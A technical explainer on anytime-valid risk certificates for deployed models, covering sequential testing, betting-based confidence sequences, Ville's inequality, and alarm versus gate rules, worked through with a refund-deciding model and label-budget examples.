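# Anytime-valid risk certificates from few labels: deciding when a deployed system needs intervention

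## Monitoring a deployed system when labels are scarce

An anytime-valid risk certificate is a statistical bound on how often a deployed system produces bad outputs. The bound stays valid however often operators check it and whenever they stop, so they can use it to decide whether the system needs intervention. The system may be an image classifier, a medical model or a language-model agent. Each produces outputs continually, but someone with the right knowledge has to judge whether an output is bad. The theory comes from sequential analysis, the branch of statistics for data that arrive piece by piece, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s.

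An online shop might use a model to decide refund requests. The model handles 1,000 requests a day, and the shop's reviewers have time to check a random 50 of them. The operator must use those 50 verdicts to decide whether to leave the model running, restrict it (for example, to small refunds), roll it back to an earlier version or retrain it.

A *label* is a reviewer's trusted verdict on one output. Each label gives a *loss*, a score between 0 and 1. Here the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. *Risk* is the mean loss, and the *limit*, $\tau$, is the highest risk the operator will tolerate, which the shop sets at 10%. The *label budget* is the number of labels the shop can afford, here 50 a day, or one output in twenty. Labels also arrive late, by a lag called the *label delay*. If a reviewer needs two days to get the parcel records, the system makes about 2,000 more decisions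 before the verdicts on today's cases arrive. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes how this delay can let a system run in an unsafe state unnoticed, or lead it to overreact and incur needless costs.

Risk is a mean loss, so it depends on which outputs are averaged. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) tracks the running risk, which is the expected loss averaged over all time since deployment. Lamaakal and colleagues bound the mean loss over a *window*, meaning the most recent N outputs. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the shop's model errs on 4% of requests for 90 days and then, after a faulty update, on 20%. A week after the update, the running risk is only about 5%, well under the limit, while the risk over a window of the last 7,000 requests is 20%. The running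 risk would take 54 days at the higher error rate to reach 10%.

### A change in the inputs is not a rise in risk

Monitoring only the requests requires no work from reviewers, but it can raise false alarms and miss real harm. Many tools do this by comparing recent inputs with a reference sample and raising a flag when the two differ. In December, such a tool may raise a flag because the shop gets far more requests about late parcels, even though the model handles them well. If the shop rewrites its refund policy in January, many of the model's decisions may become wrong, but the tool will raise no flag because the requests look the same as before.

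Podkopaev and Ramdas build their method on the distinction between shifts that harm a model's accuracy and shifts that don't. In one of their simulations, the data consist of two classes of points, and the share of one class drops from 70% to 30%. A model that separated the classes well before this large shift still does so afterwards when the classes lie far apart, but changes in the class shares can reduce accuracy a lot when the classes overlap. They also trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones and tested whether its error rate had risen by more than 10%. Moving the digit within the frame consistently raised the error rate past that threshold, while motion blur and zigzag lines did so less reliably or not at all. To a human eye, moving the digit is arguably the mildest of the distortions.

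They then tried a detector that looks for any departure from independent, identically distributed data. Even with a score based on true labels, it behaved much the same under harmless and harmful slow drift. When the harmful distribution was in place from the first day, the detector found nothing, because the distribution never changed and there was no departure to detect.

Some methods try to estimate the risk itself without labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, argue that such methods can give guarantees only by making assumptions about the deployed model's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy). Operators can hardly verify these assumptions in the field, and the methods typically need many samples. Signals that don't require labels can still help an operator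 judge when to collect labels, but can't replace them.

### Why an ordinary interval fails under repeated looks

On the first day the reviewers find 3 wrong decisions among their 50, a rate of 6%. A standard exact 95% confidence interval for the true risk then runs from 1.3% to 16.5%. The 95% figure assumes that the operator fixes the number of labels in advance and computes the interval once. The shop's operator instead recomputes the interval after every batch and acts on the first day it clears the limit. Each recomputation is another chance for an unlucky sample to produce a misleading interval, and acting on the first striking result makes the operator more likely to act on such a sample.

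In 1974, the medical statistician Klim McPherson warned clinicians in a two-page note that ten unadjusted looks at accumulating trial data raise a nominal 5% false-positive rate to nearly 20%, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article*.

In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated 20,000 studies of a reading app that had no effect, with a look at the data after every 10 pupils per group. A single test at the planned end gave a false positive in 5.1% of studies, close to the intended 5%. Stopping at the first significant result gave a false positive in 19.5% of studies by the tenth look and 37.6% by the hundredth. If the looks were independent, the rate would be 40% after ten and nearly 100% after a hundred. It grows more slowly because successive looks share most of their data. The shop looks once a day, so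 it would reach ten looks in ten days and a hundred in a little over three months.

*Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, notes that with unlimited data, repeated testing at a fixed level reaches a false-positive rate of 100%. This happens because an ordinary interval extends a fixed number of standard errors to each side of the running average, and the average will eventually be further than that from the true mean. The paper also simulated a more cautious user, who acts only once a sample-size calculator confirms that the data suffice for an effect as large as the one observed. That user's error rate was still more than twice the nominal rate with 10,000 observations, which is 200 days of labels for the shop.

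Most of these figures count errors in both directions, but an operator watching for deterioration cares about only one. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) simulated the one-sided case with two equally good systems, checking an ordinary 95% interval for their difference after each batch and stopping as soon as its lower end rose above zero. A single planned look would have wrongly found a difference 2.5% of the time, while the repeated looks did so in 16.38% of 10,000 runs. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran the experiment closest to the shop's stream of zeros and ones. They drew 0/1 data with a known mean and recomputed an ordinary lower bound as the data came in. The bound kept its 10% error rate at any single look but quickly exceeded it under continuous monitoring.

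These numbers measure how often an interval misses the true value at some point. False alarms occur at the same rate only when the system's true risk is right at the limit. A model with a true risk of 2% will seldom set off an alarm at a 10% limit, even with careless statistics. Cases near the limit are the hard ones, and they are where an operator most needs the stated error rate to be accurate.

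The older remedy is to make each look stricter. In McPherson's example of ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. This works for a trial whose protocol fixes the number of looks, but a deployed model has no set end point, and its operator will look whenever a complaint comes in. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried extending the idea to infinitely many looks by giving each a shrinking share of the permitted error. The resulting bounds are valid but looser than necessary, because the correction ignores how much data the looks have in common. When the share was halved at each look, the intervals did not narrow as labels accumulated.

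What the shop needs is an *anytime-valid* bound. In plain words, the operator gets a single allowance of error for the whole life of the certificate, instead of a fresh one at each look. Write $R_t$ for the risk at look $t$, $L_t$ and $U_t$ for the lower and upper bounds the operator computes then, and $\delta$ for the error level, the permitted probability that the certificate is ever wrong. The requirement is

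$$\mathbb{P}\big(L_t \le R_t \le U_t \ \text{ for every } t \ge 1\big) \ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

This interval differs from an ordinary one only in that the words "for every" are inside the probability. An ordinary interval satisfies the inequality for each $t$ separately. With $\delta$ = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that none of the intervals is ever wrong, and so at least a 95% chance that the one the operator acts on is right. *Always Valid Inference* states the condition in terms of the interval acted on, which must hold at any stopping time, meaning any rule for stopping that uses only the data so far. The operator need not choose the rule beforehand. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the stopping time as "possibly not anticipated or specified in advance", and the survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) allows stopping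 "for any reason whatsoever".

Confidence sequences and e-processes meet this requirement. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value. An e-process is a running measure of evidence, updated like a gambler's winnings. Both keep errors low in the same simulations where ordinary intervals fail. In Patra and Jha's study, the anytime-valid rule gave false positives about 2% of the time after a hundred looks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a similar contrast for survey experiments tested after every 10 respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. The conventional test's false positive rate was severely inflated, while the anytime-valid test's rate stayed below 5%. Hait's version made no errors in 10,000 runs, though Hait notes that the guarantee rests on the mathematics and not on the observed zero. Anytime-valid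 intervals are wider than ordinary ones for the same number of labels.

### An alarm and a gate

The two ends of the interval support different decisions. An *alarm test* signals that intervention is needed once the lower bound exceeds the limit, $L_t > \tau$. If the true risk never exceeds the limit and the certificate is correct, then $L_t \le R_t \le \tau$ at every look, so no alarm occurs. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most $\delta$, however long monitoring continues. Podkopaev and Ramdas and Zhang and colleagues use this rule with a limit based on past performance. They add a tolerance to an upper bound on the model's risk before deployment, and raise the alarm when the lower bound on the running risk exceeds the sum.

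A *gate* lets the system act only while the upper bound is at or below the limit, $U_t \le \tau$. If the true risk is above the limit and the certificate is correct, then $U_t \ge R_t > \tau$ and the gate is shut. The chance that the system ever acts while its risk is too high is therefore at most $\delta$. Lamaakal and colleagues use this rule. When their gate shuts, the system switches to a *fallback*, in which the model abstains or hands the case to a person.

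The alarm test limits needless interventions but doesn't guarantee that it will catch harm, while the gate limits unsafe operation but doesn't guarantee that it will let a good model through. With plenty of labels the two rules nearly always agree. With few they can disagree, as they do for the shop on its first day. The ordinary interval ran from 1.3% to 16.5%, and an anytime-valid one would be wider. The lower bound is far below 10%, so there is no alarm, but the upper bound is above 10%, so the gate stays shut. Both rules are working as designed, because the data don't settle whether the model is within the limit.

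The absence of an alarm therefore does not show that a system is safe. If an operator collects no labels, the lower bound on the risk is 0 and the upper bound is 1, so the alarm stays silent whether the model is flawless or gets every request wrong. Cutting the label budget makes an alarm fire less often, which can look like an improvement on a dashboard. The same cut also makes a gate harder to open, which people soon notice and complain about.

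The choice between the rules therefore determines whether the system keeps running while the labels are still inconclusive. At the shop, a shut gate would send 1,000 requests a day to staff who can look at 50, so most customers would wait. A wrong refund costs a little money and the shop can usually correct it, so an alarm test seems the sensible default there. Where a bad output does damage that nobody can undo, the same reasoning favors the gate. An operator can also use both rules on the same labels without increasing the probability of error, because the formula above covers both bounds at once.

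Neither rule determines which remedy to use. Lamaakal and colleagues complain that most monitoring ends at the alarm, without a plan for choosing between recalibrating, asking for more labels, rolling back and retraining, or for weighing the budget and the waiting time needed between heavy interventions. In their design, an open gate permits light corrections, and a closed one triggers the fallback and then escalation, which can mean buying labels, rolling back or retraining. Escalation needs some care because the gate uses only the upper bound, which can exceed the limit merely because labels are few. Retraining the shop's model after its first day would be an expensive response to 3 errors in 50. While the lower bound is still under the limit, it is better to buy more labels first.

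## How an anytime-valid bound is built

An anytime-valid bound starts from a bet against the statement "the risk is at most $\tau$", with a bettor staking money on each new label. If the statement is true, the bettor has little chance of ever getting rich, however long the betting goes on. Great wealth is therefore evidence against the statement, no matter when the operator checks.

### The bet

The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each label arrives, the bettor chooses a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/\tau$. The reviewer then gives a verdict with loss $\ell$, and the wealth changes by the factor $1+\lambda(\ell-\tau)$. Write $W_t$ for the wealth after $t$ labels:

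$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\big(1+\lambda_t(\ell_t-\tau)\big),\qquad W_0=1 .$$

The bettor's wealth grows when a loss is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. The cap on the stake keeps the smallest factor, $1-\lambda\tau$, from going below 0, so the bettor can't go into debt. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) uses this bet to monitor a deployed model whose labels cost money. Unlabeled outputs leave the wealth unchanged.

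Suppose the doubted statement is true. At every round, given everything seen so far, the mean loss of the next labelled output is at most $\tau$. Let $\mathbb{E}_{t-1}$ denote the expectation given the past. The bettor already has $W_{t-1}$ and has already chosen $\lambda_t$, so only the new loss is uncertain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t-1}[W_t]=W_{t-1}\big(1+\lambda_t(\mathbb{E}_{t-1}[\ell_t]-\tau)\big)\ \le\ W_{t-1}.$$

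Given the past, wealth can't grow on average in any single round. Chaining the rounds back to the start gives $\mathbb{E}[W_t]\le 1$ for every $t$. A process that can't grow on average in any round, given the past, is a *supermartingale*, like the wealth of someone playing a fair or unfavorable game. If every round is exactly fair, the process is also a *martingale*. As *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) points out, any product of nonnegative factors is a supermartingale if each factor has a mean of at most 1 given the past.

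The rule for choosing $\lambda$ may use every earlier label but not the current one. A bettor who saw the current label first would bet only on the bad outputs, and the wealth would grow even if the model were excellent. Under the hypothesis, the inputs may change in any way, and the risk may rise and fall as long as it stays at or below $\tau$.

### Ville's inequality

The bound on expected wealth holds at each fixed time, and an operator who looks continually needs more than that. The missing step is an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. If the hypothesis is true, then

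$$\mathbb{P}\big(W_t\ge 1/\delta\ \text{ for some } t\ge 1\big)\ \le\ \delta .$$

To prove it, suppose the bettor stakes nothing after the wealth first reaches $1/\delta$. Staking nothing is a legal bet, so the argument above still applies, and the expected wealth at any later time $N$ is at most 1. Let $p_N$ be the probability that the bettor has reached $1/\delta$ by time $N$. In those cases the bettor holds at least $1/\delta$, and in all others at least 0, so the expected wealth is at least $p_N/\delta$. Since it is also at most 1, $p_N\le\delta$. This holds for every $N$, so the probability of ever reaching $1/\delta$ is also at most $\delta$. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, gives the same proof but uses a general theorem about stopped supermartingales instead of the zero stake.

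Markov's inequality gives the same limit of $\delta$, but only at one time chosen in advance. Ville's inequality applies to the highest wealth the bettor ever reaches, so it is strictly stronger, as *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) notes. The operator can therefore raise an alarm as soon as the wealth reaches $1/\delta$. With $\delta=5\%$, the threshold is 20 and stays there however many times the operator checks.

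### Wald's test and a worked example

The arithmetic of this bet appeared in Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* of 1945. The test compares two fully specified hypotheses, for example that the risk is $\tau$ and that it is some higher value $\rho$. After each observation it updates the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under the second hypothesis than under the first. It stops when the ratio is high enough to accept $\rho$ or low enough to accept $\tau$. An alarm test keeps only the upper threshold, because monitoring would continue even after accepting $\tau$.

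With losses of 0 and 1, a failure multiplies Wald's ratio by $\rho/\tau$ and a success multiplies it by $(1-\rho)/(1-\tau)$. These are exactly the bettor's factors when

$$\lambda=\frac{\rho-\tau}{\tau(1-\tau)} .$$

So choosing a stake amounts to choosing a risk to bet on. Wald's test needs the distribution of the data under both hypotheses, which is why Podkopaev and Ramdas do not use it. A 0/1 loss meets this requirement, because its risk determines its whole distribution. A graded loss, such as 0.3 for a small overpayment, has no likelihood without a model of its distribution. The bet still works for a graded loss, because the proof above used only the mean.

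Suppose an operator has a risk limit of $\tau=5\%$ and an error level of $\delta=5\%$, and tunes the bet to a risk of 10%. The stake is then $\lambda=0.05/0.0475\approx1.053$. Each failure multiplies the wealth by 2, and each success multiplies it by 0.947. At a true risk of 5%, the average factor is $0.05\times2+0.95\times0.947=1$, so the bet is fair.

After 100 labels with ten failures, the wealth is $2^{10}\times0.947^{90}\approx7.9$ (with the success factor unrounded), which is below the alarm threshold of 20. Eleven failures give about 17, and twelve give about 35, which raises an alarm. An ordinary exact test planned for a single look at 100 labels would reject at ten failures, since a system with a 5% risk produces ten or more only 2.8% of the time. The anytime-valid test needs two more failures here because it lets the operator check after every label.

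These figures assume that the wealth had not reached 20 earlier. Five failures in a row at the start would have taken it to 32 and raised the alarm. The operator may act on that alarm even if the wealth later falls, because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that a false alarm ever occurs.

Taking logarithms turns the rule into a straight line, and the alarm goes off once the number of failures reaches about $4.0+0.072\,t$. The constant term guards against false alarms from bad luck early on. The slope is a bigger problem, because a system can be over the limit and still accumulate failures more slowly than the line rises. If the true risk is 6%, for example, the system is over the limit, but its failures grow as $0.06\,t$, so the alarm may never go off.

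Cao gives the general formula for this effect. If the true risk is $r$, the logarithm of the wealth grows per label by an average of

$$\mathrm{kl}(r,\tau)-\mathrm{kl}(r,\rho),\qquad \mathrm{kl}(a,b)=a\log\frac ab+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The kl term measures how far apart two risks are and is 0 when they are equal. The wealth grows fastest when the bettor has guessed the risk correctly. In the example, it grows by about 2.1% per label at a true risk of 10%, breaks even at 7.2%, and typically shrinks by 1.7% per label at 5%. A single fixed bet is valid at every true risk but useful only at some, so most of the work in building a good bound is hedging or adapting the bet.

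### Reversing the bet to certify safety

A gate needs evidence that the risk is low, so the bettor now bets against the statement "the risk is at least $\tau$". The factor becomes $1-\lambda(\ell-\tau)$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/(1-\tau)$, so the bettor's wealth grows after a success and shrinks after a failure. The proof is the same with the signs reversed, and wealth reaching $1/\delta$ certifies that the risk is below $\tau$.

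Suppose the limit is again 5% and the bettor bets on a risk of 2%. Each success multiplies the wealth by 1.032, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4. Certification takes 97 labels if there are no failures and 127 if there is one. Betting on a risk of zero could certify the system after 59 labels without a failure, but a single failure would permanently reduce the wealth to zero.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, hedge between such bets. Their "failures" are decisions that a model update changes outside the area its developer had declared, and the operator wants to certify that these are rare. They bet half of the starting wealth on a failure rate of zero and spread the other half over nine rates between zero and the limit. A failure then wipes out the first half, but the other bets survive. With a limit of 2% and no failures, their test certifies after 172 samples.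 Betting everything on zero would take 149, so hedging requires 23 more samples, which seems a small increase for the protection it gives.

They also simulated updates whose true rate was exactly the 2% limit. Recomputing an ordinary exact upper bound after every five samples wrongly certified 33% of them. The hedged bet wrongly certified 3.3%, not far below the permitted 5%.

### From many tests to one confidence sequence

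A bet against a single value answers a yes-or-no question about that value. To get an interval, the bettor plays a separate game against every candidate risk $m$ between 0 and 1, all on the same labels. The confidence set after $t$ labels consists of the candidates that have survived:

$$C_t=\{\,m\in[0,1]:\ W_t(m)<1/\delta\,\}.$$

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) present this as a general method in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. The guarantee holds because the set misses the true risk only if the wealth in the game against the true risk reaches $1/\delta$, and by Ville's inequality the probability that this ever happens is at most $\delta$.

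The infinitely many simultaneous tests need no correction because only one of the candidates is the true risk. Rejecting any other candidate is correct, so a false rejection can occur only in the test of the true risk.

An operator can also use a confidence sequence to test any single value, rejecting it once the interval excludes it. The alarm rule $L_t>\tau$ is such a test. An operator who wants only a lower bound needs only upward bets in the games and can assign all of $\delta$ to them. A two-sided interval usually splits $\delta$ equally between upward and downward bets, which doubles the threshold for each.

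Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that coverage at all times simultaneously is equivalent to coverage at any random time, including one chosen in hindsight. An auditor who searches a year of intervals for the most suspicious one therefore still gets the stated coverage. They also point out that inverting Wald's test with one fixed bet gives an interval whose width never shrinks to zero, for the same reason that the alarm above never detected a risk of 6%.

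The four constructions that follow avoid this, and their guarantees hold at every sample size. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) reviews *asymptotic* confidence sequences, whose guarantees are weaker because they rely on large samples, like the central limit theorem intervals they extend.

The shop's first 20 days serve as a shared example. In that time, its reviewers labelled 1,000 decisions and found 60 wrong, an observed error rate of 6%. The shop's limit is 10% and $\delta$ is 5%.

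### Hoeffding's bound with a union bound

Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 gives an interval for a sample size chosen in advance. Its proof uses the factor $\exp(\lambda(\ell-\mu)-\lambda^2/8)$, which has an expected value of at most 1 when the loss $\ell$ is between 0 and 1 and has mean $\mu$. The running product of these factors over independent losses is therefore a supermartingale, meaning that it is never expected to grow at the next step. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (2018) shows that Hoeffding's bound and many other classical ones follow from supermartingales of this kind.

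The simplest way to make the interval valid at all times is to divide $\delta$ among the sample sizes. Sample size $t$ gets the share $\delta_t=6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$, and all the shares add up to $\delta$. By the *union bound*, the chance that any interval fails is at most the sum of their separate chances. Writing $\hat r_t$ for the observed mean loss, the interval is

$$\hat r_t\ \pm\ \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_t)}{2t}},\qquad \delta_t=\frac{6\delta}{\pi^2t^2}.$$

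At 1,000 labels, Hoeffding's ordinary interval extends 4.3 percentage points on each side of the estimate. The union bound raises this to 9.5 points, so the upper bound on the shop's risk is 15.5% and the gate stays shut.

The width comes from two sources. One is the union bound, which ignores the data that successive looks have in common. A *mixture* removes most of this waste. The bettor divides the starting wealth over a whole range of stakes and lets every portion run. An average of supermartingales is again a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies to the total. If the stakes follow a normal distribution, Howard and colleagues get the half-width

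$$\frac1t\sqrt{(v+\kappa)\,\log\frac{v+\kappa}{\delta^2\kappa}},\qquad v=\frac t4 ,$$

where $\kappa$ sets the sample size at which the interval is tightest. Tuned for 1,000 labels, it is 4.8 points. The tuning need not be precise. At the chosen sample size the boundary is about 3.0 standard errors from the mean, and at a hundred times that size it is about 3.6.

The remaining source is the term $\lambda^2/8$, which assumes the largest variance that a loss between 0 and 1 can have, 1/4. The shop's losses have a variance of about 0.056. In simulations by Howard and colleagues, the Hoeffding intervals did well for a fair coin but were far too wide for failures with a rate of 1%. A deployed system worth keeping is closer to the 1% case.

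### The Beta mixture for losses of 0 and 1

For 0/1 losses there is no need to guess at the variance, since the risk fixes it. The bettor can use Wald's likelihood ratio and spread the starting wealth evenly over every alternative risk $q$ between 0 and 1. If $S_t$ is the number of failures, the wealth in the game against $m$ is

$$W_t(m)=\frac{\int_0^1 q^{S_t}(1-q)^{t-S_t}\,dq}{m^{S_t}(1-m)^{t-S_t}}
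=\frac{B(1+S_t,\,1+t-S_t)}{m^{S_t}(1-m)^{t-S_t}},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, a standard name for the integral on top. The interval contains all $m$ for which this is below $1/\delta$. The construction goes back to Ville's own thesis. Usama and Qadir use it for their confidence sequence and assume that the outcomes are independent with one constant rate.

For the shop's 1,000 labels, the anytime-valid interval runs from 3.6% to 9.2%, so the gate opens. On the first day, with 3 failures in 50 labels, it ran from 0.4% to 23.2%, while the ordinary interval ran from 1.3% to 16.5%.

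Much of the remaining width arises because the true risk is unknown. In the example with the 5% limit, twelve failures in 100 labels gave the tuned bet a wealth of 35. The Beta mixture has only 3.5 at that point and needs fourteen failures to pass 20, because it put most of its starting money on risks such as 40% or 70%, which the data quickly ruled out.

With no failures, Usama and Qadir's upper bound is at most $\log((t+1)/\delta)/t$, and they attribute the $t+1$ to the unknown rate rather than to repeated looks at the data. In their simulation of updates whose risk was exactly at the limit, the mixture wrongly certified 0.05%, a hundredth of what $\delta$ permits. An operator with one fixed limit is better off with a one-sided bet aimed at that limit. The mixture is for operators who want a bound on the risk itself or haven't chosen a limit yet.

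### The empirical-Bernstein mixture

Graded losses need a bound that learns the variance from the data. An *empirical-Bernstein* bound does this, and the version by Howard and colleagues also copes with a risk that changes over time. Let $\mu_i$ be the true risk at the moment of label $i$, and let $\hat\ell_i$ be any forecast of the loss made beforehand, such as the average of the earlier losses. The derivation starts from an inequality that holds for any number $y\ge-1$ and any $\lambda$ from 0 up to but not including 1:

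$$e^{\lambda y-\psi(\lambda)y^2}\le 1+\lambda y,\qquad \psi(\lambda)=-\log(1-\lambda)-\lambda .$$

Put in the forecast error $y=\ell_i-\hat\ell_i$. The right-hand side then has the mean $1+\lambda(\mu_i-\hat\ell_i)$, which is at most $e^{\lambda(\mu_i-\hat\ell_i)}$. Dividing both sides by this last quantity cancels the forecast everywhere except in the squared term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{i-1}\Big[\exp\big(\lambda(\ell_i-\mu_i)-\psi(\lambda)(\ell_i-\hat\ell_i)^2\big)\Big]\le 1 .$$

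Each label contributes a factor with a mean of at most 1, so the product over all labels is a supermartingale. Each factor compares a loss with the true risk at that moment, whatever that risk was. The bound covers the running risk, which is the sum of the true risks divided by $t$.

As before, the bettor spreads the wealth over many stakes, with a density $f(\lambda)$. Let $V_t=\sum_{i\le t}(\ell_i-\hat\ell_i)^2$ be the total squared forecast error. The interval is

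$$\hat r_t\pm\frac{u(V_t)}{t},\qquad u(V)=\sup\Big\{s:\int_0^1 e^{\lambda s-\psi(\lambda)V}f(\lambda)\,d\lambda<\frac2\delta\Big\}.$$

A computer has to solve for $u$ numerically. Howard and colleagues recommend a gamma-shaped density for $f$, which makes the integral tractable. They also give a formula that a spreadsheet can handle. At the 95% level, with $V_t$ replaced by 1 if it is smaller, the half-width is

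$$\frac{1.7\sqrt{V_t\,(\log\log(2V_t)+3.8)}+3.4\log\log(2V_t)+13}{t}.$$

This version uses a union bound over stretches of time, each twice as long as the last when measured by $V_t$, instead of over every sample size. The number of stretches grows only like the logarithm of $V_t$, and the union bound over them produces the double logarithm in the formula.

The first term shrinks when the losses vary little or the forecasts are good. Forecasts may use seasonal patterns or a machine-learning model, and a poor forecast widens the interval but does not invalidate it. The constant 13 widens the interval most when labels are few. With 50 labels, it alone adds 26 percentage points. At the shop's 1,000 labels, the half-width is 4.8 points, which is no better than the tuned Hoeffding mixture, and this bound becomes tighter than the mixture only with more labels. The numerical version may be tighter.

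Howard and colleagues tried dropping the extra terms and plugging the estimated variance into the normal mixture. For failures with a rate of 1%, the resulting intervals were too narrow and missed the true rate too often. The empirical-Bernstein intervals kept their error rate and were only slightly wider at large sample sizes. They were also nearly as narrow as those from the Beta mixture, even though the Beta mixture uses the fact that the losses are 0 or 1.

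### Adaptive betting

The Hoeffding and empirical-Bernstein factors both lose a little money on average even when the hypothesis is exactly true, because their derivations round up. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas go back to the plain factor $1+\lambda(\ell-m)$, which is exactly fair when $m$ is the true risk, and put the effort into choosing $\lambda$. They bet half the wealth on a risk above $m$ and half on a risk below it:

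$$W_t^{+}(m)=\prod_{i=1}^t\big(1+\lambda_i^{+}(\ell_i-m)\big),\qquad
W_t^{-}(m)=\prod_{i=1}^t\big(1-\lambda_i^{-}(\ell_i-m)\big).$$

A candidate $m$ stays in the interval while the larger of $\tfrac12W_t^{+}(m)$ and $\tfrac12W_t^{-}(m)$ is below $1/\delta$. The recommended stake is

$$\lambda_i=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{\hat\sigma_{i-1}^2\; i\,\log(i+1)}},$$

where $\hat\sigma_{i-1}^2$ estimates the variance from the earlier labels and starts at 1/4. A cap of $c/m$ on upward bets and $c/(1-m)$ on downward bets, with $c$ equal to 1/2 or 3/4, prevents ruin. The formula comes from asking which constant stake would give the narrowest interval at one planned sample size. The factor $\log(i+1)$ then spreads the effort over all sample sizes.

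The bettor takes large risks early, when little is known, and smaller ones later. In the game against $m=5\%$, the first upward stake is about 6.5, so a failure on the first label multiplies the half of the wealth that is bet upward by 7.2, and a success multiplies it by 0.67. By the hundredth label, if about 6% have been failures, the stake has fallen to roughly 0.5.

A computer finds the interval by testing a fine grid of candidate values, because there is no closed formula. The result depends on the order in which the failures occurred. The method assumes that every labelled loss has the same expected value given the past, but the losses needn't be independent or have the same distribution. The interval's width depends on the estimated variance, the error level and a logarithmic term that widens it to cover all sample sizes.

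Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove that there is always a bet that does at least as well as Hoeffding's factor. As a result, for a fixed sample size of at least 148 labels, a suitable 95% betting interval lies inside Hoeffding's. In their simulations, adaptive bets clearly outperformed the other methods when the losses had low variance and a skewed distribution, and did about as well as the others when the losses were fair coin flips.

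For 0/1 losses, the gap between betting and the Beta mixture is smaller than the formulas suggest. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that every martingale that starts at 1 and stays fair and nonnegative for all bounded losses with mean $m$ is a sequence of plain bets. The Beta mixture is also such a sequence, in which the bettor takes the risk to be $(S_{i-1}+1)/(i+1)$, the observed failure rate with one imaginary failure and one imaginary success added. The shop's losses are all 0 or 1, so it can use the simpler Beta mixture formula and lose little. A shop that scored each refund by the share of money misdirected would have more reason to bet adaptively.

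### When the risk drifts

If the risk changes, only two of the four constructions stay valid, Hoeffding's interval with the union bound and the empirical-Bernstein mixture, and their intervals then cover the running risk. The Beta mixture and the adaptive betting interval need a constant risk. For this reason Podkopaev and Ramdas, who otherwise prefer betting for its tighter intervals, switch to the empirical-Bernstein mixture when the risk may vary. Zhang and colleagues also use this mixture to handle varying risk, treating each round's average loss as one observation.

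Unlike the betting interval, a one-sided bet against a fixed limit tests the hypothesis that the risk is at or below $\tau$ at every moment, so its guarantee holds even if the risk drifts below the limit. But an alarm then indicates that the risk exceeded $\tau$ at some moment, not that the running risk did. In the example of the faulty update, which raised the shop's error rate from 4% to 20%, the running risk took 54 days to reach the limit. An adaptive bettor can stake little before the update, bet heavily afterwards and reach a wealth of 20 much sooner. The alarm would be false as a statement about the running risk, but most operators would welcome it. Change detectors build on this kind of bet.

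Drift also rules out a popular refinement, which is to intersect all the intervals so far. This works if the risk is constant, because every interval then estimates the same value. The intersection is never wider than the latest interval and can be much narrower. If the risk changes, early intervals estimate a value that no longer applies, and the intersection can become empty. Some systems then discard all the data and start again. Howard and colleagues object that the operator goes from a very precise estimate to almost none between one label and the next, and that the estimate just before the reset may have been misleading. Under drift, they advise using the intervals without intersecting them.

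## How many labels a certificate needs

To certify that a system's risk is at most 5%, with an error level of $\delta=5\%$, an operator needs at least 59 labels, even if reviewers find no failures. Most bounds require more labels. The minimum of 59 comes from the betting rule that certifies the system once the bettor's wealth reaches $1/\delta=20$. These counts assume randomly chosen outputs and a constant risk.

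A bettor who stakes everything on a risk of zero multiplies the wealth by $1/0.95$ with each clean label, and $(1/0.95)^n$ passes 20 at $n=59$. A bet tuned to a risk of 1% multiplies it by $0.99/0.95$ and needs 73 clean labels. The uniform Beta mixture has a wealth of $(1/0.95)^n/(n+1)$ after $n$ clean labels, which passes 20 at $n=158$. The one-sided Hoeffding bound with a union bound certifies once $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta_n)/(2n)}\le0.05$, with $\delta_n=6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$ as before, which takes about 4,020 clean labels. Hoeffding's bound assumes the worst-case variance, so each clean label adds only 0.005 to the logarithm of the evidence, compared with 0.051 for the bet on zero risk. The union bound also raises the total log evidence needed from 3.0 to about 20.

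If one of the labels is a failure, the all-or-nothing bet loses everything. In the bet tuned to 1%, a failure multiplies the wealth by $0.01/0.05=0.2$, and the bettor needs 40 more labels without a failure to make up for it.

| Bound, for a 5% limit and a 5% error level | Labels with no failure | Labels with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test, size fixed in advance | 59 | 93 |
| All-or-nothing bet | 59 | never |
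| Hedged bet (half on zero, half on nine other rates) | 68 | 151 |
| Bet tuned to 1% | 73 | 113 |
| Uniform Beta mixture | 158 | 210 |
| Hoeffding with union bound | about 4,020 | about 4,060 |

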